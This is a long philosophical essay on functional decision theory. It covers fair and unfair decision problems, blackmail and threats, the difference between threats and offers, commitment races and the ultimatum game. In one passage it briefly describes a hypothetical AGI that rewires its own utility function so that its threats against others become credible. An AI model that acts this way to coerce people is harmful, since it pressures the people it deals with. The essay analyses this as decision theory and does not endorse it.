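Yudkowsky and Soares concede that "no decision theory is safe" from someone who punishes agents for their decision procedure, so they claim superiority for FDT only in fair problems. They require that the outcome depend only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand and that her beliefs be accurate.

One example of an unfair problem involves a silly theory that tells an agent to always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. Following this rule usually works out badly, but a predictor could reward only the people who follow it and punish everyone else, and then they would do better than anyone. The Alignment Forum entry *fair problem class* gives a version with money. It is fair to pay $10 to anyone who chooses X, but unfair to pay only those who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet and not those who choose it because they want money.

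Causal decision theorists have long said that Newcomb's problem is rigged to punish them for their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor ignores how an agent reaches her decision. Anybody who predictably takes one box gets the million, including an agent who chooses alphabetically and takes one box because "one" comes before "two". This answer works only if it is fair to reward predicted acts. A causal decision theorist could insist that a fair outcome depends only on acts the agent has actually performed. Newcomb's problem is unfair by that standard, and no theory beats CDT on problems that meet it.

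Schwarz makes a similar complaint. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. If it means the kind of dependence that interests causal decision theorists, Newcomb's problem is unfair because the agent doesn't control the contents of the opaque box. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. This seems a little harsh, since FDT agrees with CDT wherever only performed acts matter, and its defenders can say that it also handles a wider class of problems. But his complaint does mean that a good record on fair problems cannot settle which theory is right, because the parties disagree about which problems are fair.

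### A problem for any theory

The definition raises a difficulty even for those who accept it. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct a problem in which a chosen theory does worse than some alternative, even though nobody checks which theory the player follows.

Call the chosen theory XDT. The player may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes worked out what XDT permits in this very problem. He left the opaque box empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 inside. The player knows all this. Assuming that a theory must always permit at least one act, there are three cases:

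- XDT permits only the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, and anyone who does the opposite gets $2,000.
- XDT permits only the opaque box. Its followers get nothing, and anyone who does the opposite gets $1,000.
- XDT permits either box. The opaque box is then empty, so someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT, and better than some.

Suppose XDT is FDT. An FDT agent sees that the contents of the opaque box depend on what FDT recommends. If it recommends "opaque", she gets nothing, and if it recommends "transparent", she gets $1,000. So she takes the transparent box and leaves $2,000 in the opaque one. A CDT agent who can follow this reasoning takes the opaque box and gets the $2,000. Adding a special clause to FDT for this problem doesn't help, because the same method produces a new problem for the amended theory.

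It is hard to say what makes this problem unfair. As Skalse observes, it has a winning choice, the boxes are in the same state for every player, and the payoff depends only on which box the player takes. The person who fills the boxes only needs to compute what XDT recommends, and does not need to predict the player.

Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same difficulty in a footnote. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. Fiona always loses this game of "act differently from Fiona", while Carl, their CDT agent, may win. On the face of it, the game meets their definition of fairness, because the punishment depends on what a player does and not on why. They still consider it unfair to Fiona, and suggest comparing her result with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl". But they admit that nobody knows a principled, general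 way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another, or whether a counterpart always exists.

"Always loses" is too strong if Fiona can toss a coin that her copy can't reproduce. With two acts available, she and the copy would then match only half the time. An adversary can counter this by using ten boxes. He calculates how likely an FDT agent is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, breaking ties by lowest number. Fiona's best option is to pick at random, which gives her a 10% chance of the money. Carl works out that she will pick at random, concludes that the prize must be in box 1, and takes it. With a thousand boxes, Fiona's chance falls to 0.1%.

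One way to defend FDT is to deny that Fiona and Carl face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes physically equivalent situations, which have the same states, acts and payoffs, from epistemically equivalent ones, in which the agents assign the same probability to everything. In the two-box problem, players who know which theory they follow have different beliefs about how their choice correlates with the contents of the opaque box. Their situations are therefore physically but not epistemically equivalent. If comparisons between theories require epistemic equivalence, the problem doesn't show that another theory outperforms FDT.

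This defence threatens the case for FDT, which rests heavily on comparing what different agents win in problems like Newcomb's. Skalse points out that a CDT agent and an EDT agent who know their own theories may also be able to predict what they will do in Newcomb's problem, and so infer what is in the box. They would then have different beliefs, and by this standard their winnings would no longer be comparable.

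Alternatively, they could say that Fiona is right to take the transparent box, since $1,000 is the most that FDT's output can secure for her. But Carl is presumably also right to take the opaque box. The rational choice in a given physical situation would then depend on which theory one already follows. Skalse finds this peculiar and suspects it amounts to saying that Fiona and Carl face different problems. A defender of FDT should find it less peculiar than most people would, because on FDT an agent's prospects depend on where else her decision procedure is running.

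### Predicted two-boxers

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues against FDT by imagining a predictor who offers the agent a box. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in it if he predicts that she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing if he predicts that she would take one, so two-boxers get rich. Bentham's Bulldog says that if this seems unfair, so is Newcomb's problem, which also ties the money in a box to the agent's judgment about a decision problem.

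Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a mind reader who pays agents predicted to two-box in Newcomb's problem. They exclude the case because it rewards behaviour in a different problem, whereas in Newcomb's problem an agent can earn the million by what she does in that same problem. However, the definition in *fair problem class* is looser, because it allows payoffs to depend on an agent's "choices and policies". What she would do in Newcomb's problem is arguably part of her policy, so the mind reader's case looks fair under that definition.

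An FDT agent may not lose in this case anyway. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, calls the case Newcomb's Revenge and adds $1,000 that the agent can also take. Suppose the predictor works by simulating her in Newcomb's problem, and she knows about him in advance. Then her best policy is to take both boxes in the simulation and the $1,000 outside it, for a total of $1,001,000. But she gets only the $1,000 if her simulated counterpart believes it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

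A reader objected that a simulated agent who could tell the two problems apart would be useless for predicting the real one. The reply was that she doesn't need to tell them apart if she has accurate beliefs about how likely each one is. Suppose both predictors are perfect and she faces Newcomb's problem. One-boxing earns her $999,000 more than two-boxing if the problem is real, but costs her $1,000,000 if it is a simulation for Newcomb's Revenge. She should therefore take one box only if the real problem is at least very slightly more common than the simulated one.

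The stakes also matter. In another example from the same discussion, the real problem offers $1 and $1,000, while the revenge version pays $1,000,000,000 to predicted two-boxers. The FDT agent then two-boxes even if the revenge version is only about a millionth as common as the real one. The literature usually considers each problem in isolation, which leaves out the influence that one problem can have on an agent's choice in another.

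An adversary might fine people whom he predicts would refuse blackmail in some other situation. If the fine were large enough, the best policy for an FDT agent might be to start paying blackmailers. Whether she should change her policy because of the fine depends on whether he would still impose it on people who ignored it.

### Procreation

Schwarz describes a case in which an FDT agent does badly without any adversary. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that he would not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent with the same father takes his own existence as settled, has no children and lives happily.

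One reader of Schwarz's post objected that the payoffs depend on the son's theory, since remaining childless leads to a good life for the CDT agent and to no life at all for the FDT agent. This is the same dispute as the one about Fiona and Carl. The two sons are physically in the same position, since each has been born and will be happier without children. Their positions differ only if one counts what depends on the output of FDT, which Schwarz thinks one should not do.

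Another reader argued that the case is impossible because the father must have been in a different position from the son, since nothing about the father's own existence gave him the same reason to have children. Schwarz replied that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. Most of the family could be right about this. The first man in the line to reason this way would have to be mistaken about his own father, but his mistake would lead him to have a son, who could then correctly believe that his father had faced the same choice and followed FDT.

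Procreation may not be a fair test. The FDT agent does worse if we hold the father's theory fixed at FDT and vary only the son's, but this resembles making Carl and Fiona both play "act differently from Fiona". Following the suggestion in the footnote, we would instead compare a father and son who both follow FDT with a father and son who both follow CDT. The CDT son would probably never have been born, since his father would have had no reason to make himself miserable. By the values Schwarz gives these men, the FDT family does better.

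The case still exposes a weakness. Schwarz emphasises that an FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT in general gave a certain recommendation, not just if she herself were disposed to act on it. Other people's use of the theory can therefore give her reasons to make herself worse off. An adversary might exploit this by surrounding her with FDT agents whose choices matter to her, even if he didn't dislike the theory.

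### Why a hostile party need not be fair

Excluding unfair problems makes sense when the aim is to compare how well theories guide choices. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the exclusion by an argument from symmetry. For every problem that rewards CDT agents for being CDT agents, there is another that rewards FDT agents for being FDT agents. Its example uses these payoffs, with deceived simulations in the second and third rows:

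| Problem | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Bonus for predicted two-boxers | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Bonus for predicted one-boxers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Bonus for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Bonus for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If each problem has the same weight, the last four cancel out, and the FDT agent's overall lead is $999,000, the same as her lead in Newcomb's problem.

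The cancelling depends on equal weights, and there is little reason to expect them when an adversary chooses the problem after learning something about his victim. If many wealthy people announced that they followed FDT, schemes for punishing FDT agents would become more common than schemes for punishing followers of the alphabetical rule. An agent's safety depends on which adversaries she is likely to meet, and she is no safer because someone else could have met adversaries who punish a different theory.

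Every theory has a possible punisher, so it is unreasonable to require that FDT agents never do worse than followers of another theory. One can still require that no adversary make money from them. The FDT agent meets this requirement in Skalse's two-box problem as it stands, because she leaves with $1,000. If the organiser charged $1,500 to play, she would foresee a $500 loss and decline. He could take money from her only by forcing her to play.

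Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT agents only bad and worse options while treating CDT agents well. He argues that an engineer who expected such an environment would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Defenders of FDT sometimes answer that being harmed is not a defect in the procedure. One of Schwarz's readers replied that a theory can improve an agent's choices but cannot change which theory she started with, so no theory could solve the problem. This is a good answer to the charge that FDT reasons badly, since an FDT agent who picks the bad option over the worse one has made no mistake. But it does not address Schwarz's point about which agent to build.

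A second answer is that an agent who foresaw the punisher would adopt a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since they claim only that FDT agents have no wish to change their theory in fair problems. An agent can decide whether to switch by comparing expected losses. Suppose switching to CDT would expose her to ten ordinary blackmailers who each take $1,000, while meeting the punisher as an FDT agent would cost her $100,000. She should switch if her chance of meeting him is above 10%.

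She also needs to switch to something he won't recognise before he inspects her. The objector in the LessWrong thread asks whether a program counts as FDT if it first checks a condition that is always true and then runs FDT. This disguise works if the punisher looks only at the program's form, but if he looks at what the program does, she has to give up some choices that FDT recommends. The objector adds that one can always imagine another adversary who punishes the disguise.

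Abandoning FDT need not be a defeat for an agent who adopted it as a means to money or a long life. The commenter regards it as a victory for the attacker, because it proves the theory exploitable. But if the agent drops FDT because something else serves her ends better, she loses only a theory, though she can't then claim that following FDT protected her.

### Staying hard to read

The commenter advises, as a "Daoist" answer, against committing to any decision theory in every situation and in a way others can detect, since an adversary can only punish FDT agents if it knows who they are.

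The objector replies that every agent is automatically committed to whatever procedure she runs, which is true even if the procedure switches between theories or consults a coin. But this answers only half of the advice, because an agent can have a fixed procedure without letting anyone see it. The objector then asks how an agent could hide her procedure, and suggests adding a lot of randomness, or making her workings extremely complicated and showing a readable part only when that helps. An FDT agent could do either if she expected to benefit, so being hard to read is not an alternative to FDT.

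Concealing her theory does not protect an FDT agent in the game "act differently from Fiona", because the person who runs it never looks at the players and needs to know only what FDT recommends. An agent who has told nobody that she follows FDT will match the copy just as reliably as one who has published the fact. Private randomness would help her, within the limits shown by the ten-box case.

Being unreadable also has disadvantages. A policy of refusing blackmail deters only blackmailers who can tell that she would refuse, and the driver in the desert won't rescue a traveller whose intentions he can't read. Ideally she would let people predict her choices while hiding the theory behind them. She can do this for a while, since someone who refuses to pay may be following FDT or may simply be proud. But the more situations in which she lets others predict her, the easier it becomes to guess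 the theory. For example, an adversary who knows that she would leave $1,000 behind in a transparent box can guess that she follows FDT without inspecting her decision procedure.

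## Adversaries who carry out the threat whatever the answer

In the other attack described in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, the blackmailer already knows that his victim follows FDT, so keeping her theory secret doesn't help her. He has taught himself to enjoy making functional decision theorists look stupid, so he is content whether she pays or refuses, and the prospect of a refusal doesn't deter him.

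The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail starts his program only if he expects the victim to pay. This makes him a responsive adversary, meaning one who threatens only when he expects to gain from the victim's reaction. An unresponsive adversary makes his threat whatever the victim's policy is and carries it out if she refuses, but spares her if she pays. If he published her secrets anyway, paying would achieve nothing and no decision theory would recommend it.

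### Threats by proxy

The defender's reply turns on how the adversary came by his values. If he originally wanted only paperclips, his victim has reason to doubt that he would go to the expense of ruining her. Once he has rewired himself to enjoy ruining people, the doubt disappears. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes this manoeuvre for an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as versatile as a human being. Such an AI could publicly change its goals so that others believed its threats. (It could also change them so that it hated giving in, which would make it a poor target, much like Schwarz's proud victim.)

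An adversary who doesn't want to adopt nasty values himself can build a second agent that has them. The program in Mechanical Blackmail is a simple example.

In each case somebody created the hostile agent because he expected it to bring in money. It does so only if the victim's policy is to pay such agents. If she refuses them, he gains nothing, and if he rewired himself, he has also stopped caring about paperclips. A would-be blackmailer who can foresee this leaves his values alone. The FDT agent takes his earlier decision into account when she chooses her policy, so she refuses, for the same reason that she refuses the program's letter.

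The reply gives the opposite advice about someone who had the hostile preference all along. The objector in the thread imagines one person who likes turning metal into paperclips and another who wants the metal to be anything else. If the second person were an FDT agent, he would pay the first to stop. The first did not acquire his preference in order to be paid for suppressing it, so refusing to pay him would only lead to more paperclips.

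FDT's advice therefore depends on the adversary's history. Two adversaries may have the same desires today, make the same demand and be equally certain to carry out the threat, yet the FDT agent will refuse one and pay the other because they came to be that way for different reasons.

### "Not if you do it anyway"

The commenter is right that a man can change his values without an incentive to, but the implications depend on why he changed them.

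If the blackmailer mistakenly expected the victim to pay, he is a fallible blackmailer and the threshold rule covers him. In that case, the rejoinder adds nothing that the defenders had not already conceded.

Alternatively, the adversary may never have cared about the payment. The commenter claims to act "because I can", not from a need to win. In that case the victim's policy did not influence his decision to become hostile, so he is not a threat by proxy, and an FDT agent who knows this pays him. The commenter says that FDT therefore demands that its followers cave in. That is correct, but it is hardly an embarrassment for FDT, because CDT and EDT agents would also hand over $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, and nearly anyone would advise them to.

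She does look stupid if she refuses him because she mistakes him for an ordinary blackmailer who altered himself for money, but her mistake is about his past. The objector says that an FDT agent would pay only if she believes the demand "isn't a threat", and an ordinary blackmailer would want her to believe that he does it for fun. So the rejoinder shows that FDT's advice depends on a fact the adversary has every reason to misrepresent, but not that the advice is bad when his motives are known.

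An adversary who prefers refusals can also reverse FDT's usual advice to refuse. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick, describes a robber who threatens to kill his victim unless she gives him money, but who has also bet that she will not comply. He would rather she refused, but he would still kill her if she did. If he predicts well and approaches only people he expects to refuse, the best policy is to pay, because he avoids people he expects to pay. The commenter's adversary is harder to deter because he approaches both people who would pay and people who would refuse.

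### Telling a threat from an offer

An FDT agent who wants to ignore threats but still trade with people whose values differ from hers must be able to tell a threat from an offer. Philosophers have found this distinction surprisingly hard to draw.

Nozick published an essay on coercion in 1969, the same year he published Newcomb's problem, and it still frames the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that threats and offers have the same form, because in both, one person will do something if and only if another person does something else. A robber will harm a passer-by if and only if she keeps her valuables, and a travel agent will provide a holiday if and only if the customer pays. Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing what happens to someone who declines with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber is making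 a threat because people who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, while the travel agent is making an offer because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one.

But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and moral baselines, and illustrates the difference with an example of Nozick's. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

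That verdict on the slave owner seems right, but it doesn't settle what an FDT agent should do. If the owner would have continued the beatings regardless, refusing prevents none of them, so an FDT agent in the slave's place performs the task if it is less bad than a beating. Suppose instead that the owner began the daily beatings so that he could sell relief from them, and that he could foresee how the slave would respond. An FDT agent then has a reason to refuse, even though the beatings are now regular and the statistical baseline therefore makes the proposal an offer. Neither baseline separates the proposals an FDT agent should accept from those it has a reason to refuse.

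David Zimmerman, one of Nozick's critics, proposed a baseline that comes closer: how the recipient would have fared without special interference by the person making the proposal. In the encyclopedia's example, an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. The wage is better than nothing, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the islander could have reached the mainland if left alone. A man who builds a tormentor and then offers to call it off is in the employer's position, since there would be no tormentor without his interference. Zimmerman's test still differs slightly from FDT's, because someone who turned himself into a tormentor on a whim has interfered just as much, yet an FDT agent should pay him.

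Like the defender's reply, Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings depends on motive. *Coercion* gives the example of an employer who announces that he will close the business if the workers vote for a union. He is making a threat if he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing only to frighten them, but he is giving a warning if he would close anyway and merely wants them to know. The handout treats the case as disputed when the employer sincerely prefers to close but announces it to sway the vote. FDT handles that case easily, because ignoring the announcement will not keep the business open, so voters should treat the closure as a natural consequence of a union vote.

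### Whose payoffs, and compared with what

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, states the distinction in terms of payoffs in *extortion and trade negotiations*. He calls a demand extortion if it meets these conditions:

- The extorter likes surrender best of all the outcomes.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default, in which nobody makes a threat.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than the default, and also worse than backing down after a refusal.
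- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The table applies these conditions to a ransom of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000. The first adversary is the one in Mechanical Blackmail, except that he can back down. The second enjoys exposing FDT agents, and seeing one ruined for refusing is worth $500 to him after his costs.

| Outcome | Adversary who wants money | Adversary who enjoys the spectacle | Victim |
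|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Victim pays | $1,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Victim refuses, adversary backs down | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Victim refuses, adversary publishes | −$1,000,000 | $500 | −$1,000,000 |

The adversary who wants money meets all of Armstrong's conditions for a true threat, but the one who enjoys the spectacle does not, because he prefers publishing to doing nothing. His victim still loses just as much and would be just as glad never to have met him. Many people would still call his demand blackmail, as a commenter on Vladimir Nesov's post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* says about a crazy person who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to spare yours.

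If the second adversary used to be like the first and changed himself for the money, he meets all the conditions when judged by his old values. The table doesn't show which column to use for him, and the defender and the commenter disagree about this.

Armstrong thinks most real disputes are about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took for granted that Cuba would have no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had in Turkey. He also describes a negotiator who says he is reasonable but may not be able to control his army when it arrives. The negotiator presents himself as someone who can help with a danger he did not create, but if he sent the army so that he could say this, the army is his proxy.

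Another of Armstrong's examples reveals a gap in the defender's reply. A photographer catches an adulterous couple on film and sells them the pictures. Suppose no photographer deliberately looks for such couples, but those who work where there are none can't make a profit, so they change jobs. Nobody has altered his values to extract money, yet the photographers who remain are in business because couples pay. Asking whether an adversary became hostile in order to collect payment is therefore too narrow. An FDT agent needs to know whether she would face fewer demands if people who reason as she does refused them. Refusal can reduce demands by driving unpaid photographers out of business, as well as by deterring adversaries who calculate that they won't be paid.

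A commenter on Nesov's post arrives at much the same test. A reputation for refusing keeps unwanted blackmailers away, but it also drives away traders one would like to keep. Another commenter worries that people who expect to bargain with her have an incentive to make themselves sadistic, so that their threats look like offers. The same comment outlines the defender's reply, which is that they would not have done so unless they had expected her to respond to incentives.

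Under this test, a threat is a demand that one does better to be known for refusing. The slogan "FDT agents refuse threats" is then empty, because it means only that they refuse when refusing is better. Nesov suspects that the ordinary concept of blackmail has a similar problem. In his view, "blackmail" may simply be what it feels like to conclude that one should not cooperate, and anyone following the rule against responding to blackmail must still rely on intuition for most of the hard part, which is deciding which cases count.

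Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas, but they define neither blackmail nor extortion, and their two examples have little in common. Nearly everyone would call Mechanical Blackmail a threat, but XOR Blackmail involves no threat, because the letter only contains news.

Functional decision theory doesn't strictly need a definition of a threat, because the agent just picks the output with the best result. But to work out that result, she must know whether the adversary's hostility depends on her policy. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate the answer in Mechanical Blackmail. An agent facing a stranger who claims to be acting for fun has no such stipulation, and the theory gives her no method for finding out.

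### One ransom, two kinds of blackmailer

Suppose again that the ransom is $1,000 and the damage $1,000,000. Of the blackmailers who take an interest in the victim, 0.2% are unresponsive. The others predict her perfectly and threaten her only if she would pay them. Her average loss per blackmailer depends on her policy:

| Policy | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0.002 × $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
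| Pay everyone | 1 × $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay only the unresponsive | 0.002 × $1,000 | $2 |

If she has to treat all the blackmailers alike, she should pay. Two fanatics in a thousand then make her a profitable target for the other 998, who would have left her alone if she had been willing to refuse. The same threshold rule applies here, with the share of unresponsive blackmailers in place of the error rate.

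Paying only the fanatics is far better than either, and she doesn't have to be especially good at recognising them. If she mistakes 10% of them for ordinary blackmailers and refuses to pay, her average loss rises from $2 to about $202. She would have to misjudge almost half of them before paying everyone became the better policy. This assumes that ordinary blackmailers don't react to her policy by pretending to be fanatics, which they have an obvious reason to do.

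Let *s* be the probability that a disguise succeeds, *R* the ransom and *K* what a refused threat costs the blackmailer. A successful disguise earns him *R* and a failed one costs him *K*, so on average he gains if *s* × *R* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *K*. That is the same as saying that *s* must exceed *K*/(*K* + *R*). With a ransom of $1,000:

| Cost of a refused threat | How often the disguise must succeed |
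|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | More than 99.9% of the time |
| $1,000 | More than half the time |
| $0 | Any chance of success is enough |

In Mechanical Blackmail, hardly any blackmailer would falsely claim to be a fanatic who carries out the threat whatever the answer. He would be risking ruin for $1,000, so he would have to be almost certain of convincing the victim. Someone who loses nothing when a threat is refused may as well claim to be a fanatic every time.

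Less dramatic threats fall in between. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. Bob might pay only people who would really press the button. If Alice would have to press it after a refusal, pretending to be one of those people is profitable when it works more than a third of the time. But if she can quietly drop the matter when he refuses, a failed pretence costs her nothing, however expensive the button is. She is deterred by the cost of being refused, which can be much lower than the cost of carrying out the threat.

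The victim cannot solve the problem just by getting better at catching impostors. In Mechanical Blackmail an impostor whom she catches has already started the program, so refusing him costs her $1,000,000 too. If impostors kept coming and she caught one in a thousand, she would lose nearly $2,000 per impostor on average, about twice what she would lose by paying them all. Her scrutiny protects her only if it discourages them from trying. (She might also refuse a few of the convincing cases at random, a device that has more to offer against stubborn bargainers.)

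### When refusal costs the adversary little

If an adversary has really changed his values, examining his present wishes will not reveal him as an extortionist. The victim would have to learn what he wanted before the change. To deter him, her policy has to influence him before he changes, when he will weigh the ransom against how bad a refusal would be by his original values. Turning himself into a tormentor could mean losing everything he used to care about, so even a small risk of refusal may dissuade him.

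Building a separate agent is a cheaper way to do the same thing. Suppose an agent that enjoys ruining people costs $50 to build, and its maker loses nothing more if a victim refuses to pay. He profits if more than one victim in twenty mistakes it for a natural fanatic and pays the $1,000. He also keeps his own values, and somebody else bears the damage. The defender is right that a policy of never paying such proxies would remove the incentive to build them. But a victim who also wants to pay natural fanatics has to tell the two apart, and each failed attempt costs the builder only $50.

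An adversary may even gain from a refusal. Someone with compromising photographs of many people might welcome one person's refusal, because publishing her pictures shows the others that he is serious. If publishing costs him $1,000 and persuades two others to pay $1,000 each who otherwise would not have, her refusal has earned him $1,000. She cannot deter him alone, but his victims could together if he expected all of them to refuse. The commenter's adversary needs no other victims, because by his present values he has nothing to lose from a refusal.

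A policy of refusal therefore deters an adversary only to the extent that a refused threat leaves him worse off, by the values he has when he decides whether to make the threat or build something that will. The victim may get more protection from increasing the harm a refusal does to the adversary than from studying his motives. If each refused demand brought him a fine of $1,000, a blackmailer who now has nothing to lose by posing as a fanatic would have to convince more than half of his victims to profit.

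## Opponents who commit first or refuse to reason

A man may be able to get money from an FDT agent just by being stubborn, without rewriting his values or disguising his motives. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, gave an example he called the "stupid winner" paradox in a list of open problems in decision theory. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total $10 or less, each player gets what he asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, would presumably ask for $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can ask for $9. The superintelligence predicts this and asks for $1, because it would get nothing if it asked for more.

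### Rocks and reasoners

One early reply was that there is no paradox. The story stipulates that the weaker player asks for $9, so he might as well be a rock with "$9" painted on it, and nobody can get more than $1 from such a rock.

Wei Dai, who proposed the updateless theory on which much of this work builds, answered that the weaker player is reasoning. That player knows the superintelligence will simulate him and choose the best response to his decision. He asks for $9 because he expects it to give in, which makes him a responsive adversary, like an ordinary blackmailer. If the superintelligence had a policy of asking for $5 whatever he did, he would do best to ask for $5 himself.

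An FDT agent should therefore hold out for $5 against the reasoner and take $1 from the rock. But she may work out what the other player will do before she has settled her own policy. Once she knows he will ask for $9, his demand looks like a fact she can only adapt to. The updateless theories that Slepnev and Wei Dai were discussing required an agent to keep to her policy after an observation, but not after a calculation.

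The same flaw can cost her the million in Newcomb's problem. In a variant that Slepnev lists as "agent simulates predictor", she has far more computing power than the predictor. He can reason about her but cannot simulate her, while she can simulate him and learn what he predicted. She will then treat the contents of box B as settled, so taking both boxes will look $1,000 better than taking only box B. He therefore predicts that she will take both and leaves box B empty, whereas an agent too slow to simulate him might have won the million.

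Someone suggested to Slepnev that the agent could decide not to simulate the predictor. That would work here, but he wanted a general theory that would imply this advice, and the formal theories of the time didn't specify when an agent should stop thinking. The obvious fix is to make the agent "logically updateless", so that she keeps to the policy that looked best before she did the calculation. Thirteen years later, Wei Dai still counted both problems as open, because nobody knew how to do this without running into other problems.

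### The race to commit

If an opponent will adapt to any decision he can foresee, an agent benefits from deciding first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides know this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, considers agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation can restrain them, as when a child refuses to give a bully her lunch money because she will meet him again tomorrow, but it may not when enough is at stake.

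Derek Parfit had described much the same contest in 1984. A man on a desert island makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to enslave his only neighbour. She frees herself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Parfit remarks that the man had foolishly failed to threaten that he would disregard this change. The neighbour could have guarded against that threat by changing before he made it.

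Kokotajlo's main illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one of them visibly throws out his steering wheel, the other has to swerve, so each wants to do it first. Being first here means binding oneself before learning, or working out, what the other has bound himself to do, rather than acting earlier in time. An agent can learn about her opponent by thinking about him, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought for long.

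Suppose that a crash costs each driver 100 points. If only one swerves, he loses 1 point and the other gains 5. Two drivers who still have their steering wheels toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 points to each on average. Let *c* be the probability that the other driver has already thrown out his wheel, unseen. The first driver's expected payoffs are:

- Throw out the wheel now: 5 × (1 − *c*) − 100 × *c*.
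- Wait and look: 2 × (1 − *c*) − 1 × *c*.

Throwing it out is better if *c* is below about 2.9%. If two drivers each put the chance at 1%, both will throw it out and each will lose 100 points.

FDT can prevent this crash if the drivers know enough about each other. A driver who knows that the other reasons exactly as she does can't treat *c* as fixed. If her procedure leads her to throw out the wheel, his will lead him to do the same, so she waits. But she has to know how their decisions are connected before she has studied him, and the race discourages her from studying him.

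One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it, so a driver could protect herself by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, since she binds herself to act on what she already believes. If each driver reasons that the other is probably not wearing one, they can still crash.

Kokotajlo thinks an agent who becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, because she resolves to follow whatever policies looked best given her beliefs at that moment. She will make demands of other agents if she believed they would study her and yield, and she will give in to any she believed had already committed to demands of their own. Either belief may be badly mistaken, since she formed it before she knew much. Kokotajlo says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had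 no way to bind himself.

A natural objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would like to think for longer, and would all be better off if everyone did, but each gains by committing a little before the others. So they may commit before they know enough to do it well.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who behave like idiots when someone appears to have made a commitment. He responds to an unfair demand by refusing it some of the time, at random, whether or not the other side committed first.

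The usual illustration is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. A CDT agent accepts $1 because it is more than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers her $1. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gets $5 from any proposer who foresees this. But she gets nothing from someone who offers $4 out of obstinacy or because he sincerely thinks $4 is fair.

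Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* develops Yudkowsky's alternative. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer tries to keep more, she accepts with a probability just below $5 divided by the amount he would keep. He then gets slightly less than $5 on average, however much he tries to keep.

| Offer | Proposer would keep | She accepts with probability | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
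|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | just under 5/6 | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | just under 5/7 | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | just under 5/8 | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 5/9 | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The shortfall below each fraction can be tiny, but it should grow as the offer gets worse, so that a greedier proposer always earns a little less on average. One reader suggested a neater rule: accept each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so that an offer of 40% of the money is accepted 40% of the time. This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice. But the responder would then reject half of all fair offers, whereas Samin recommends accepting as often as possible without rewarding greed.

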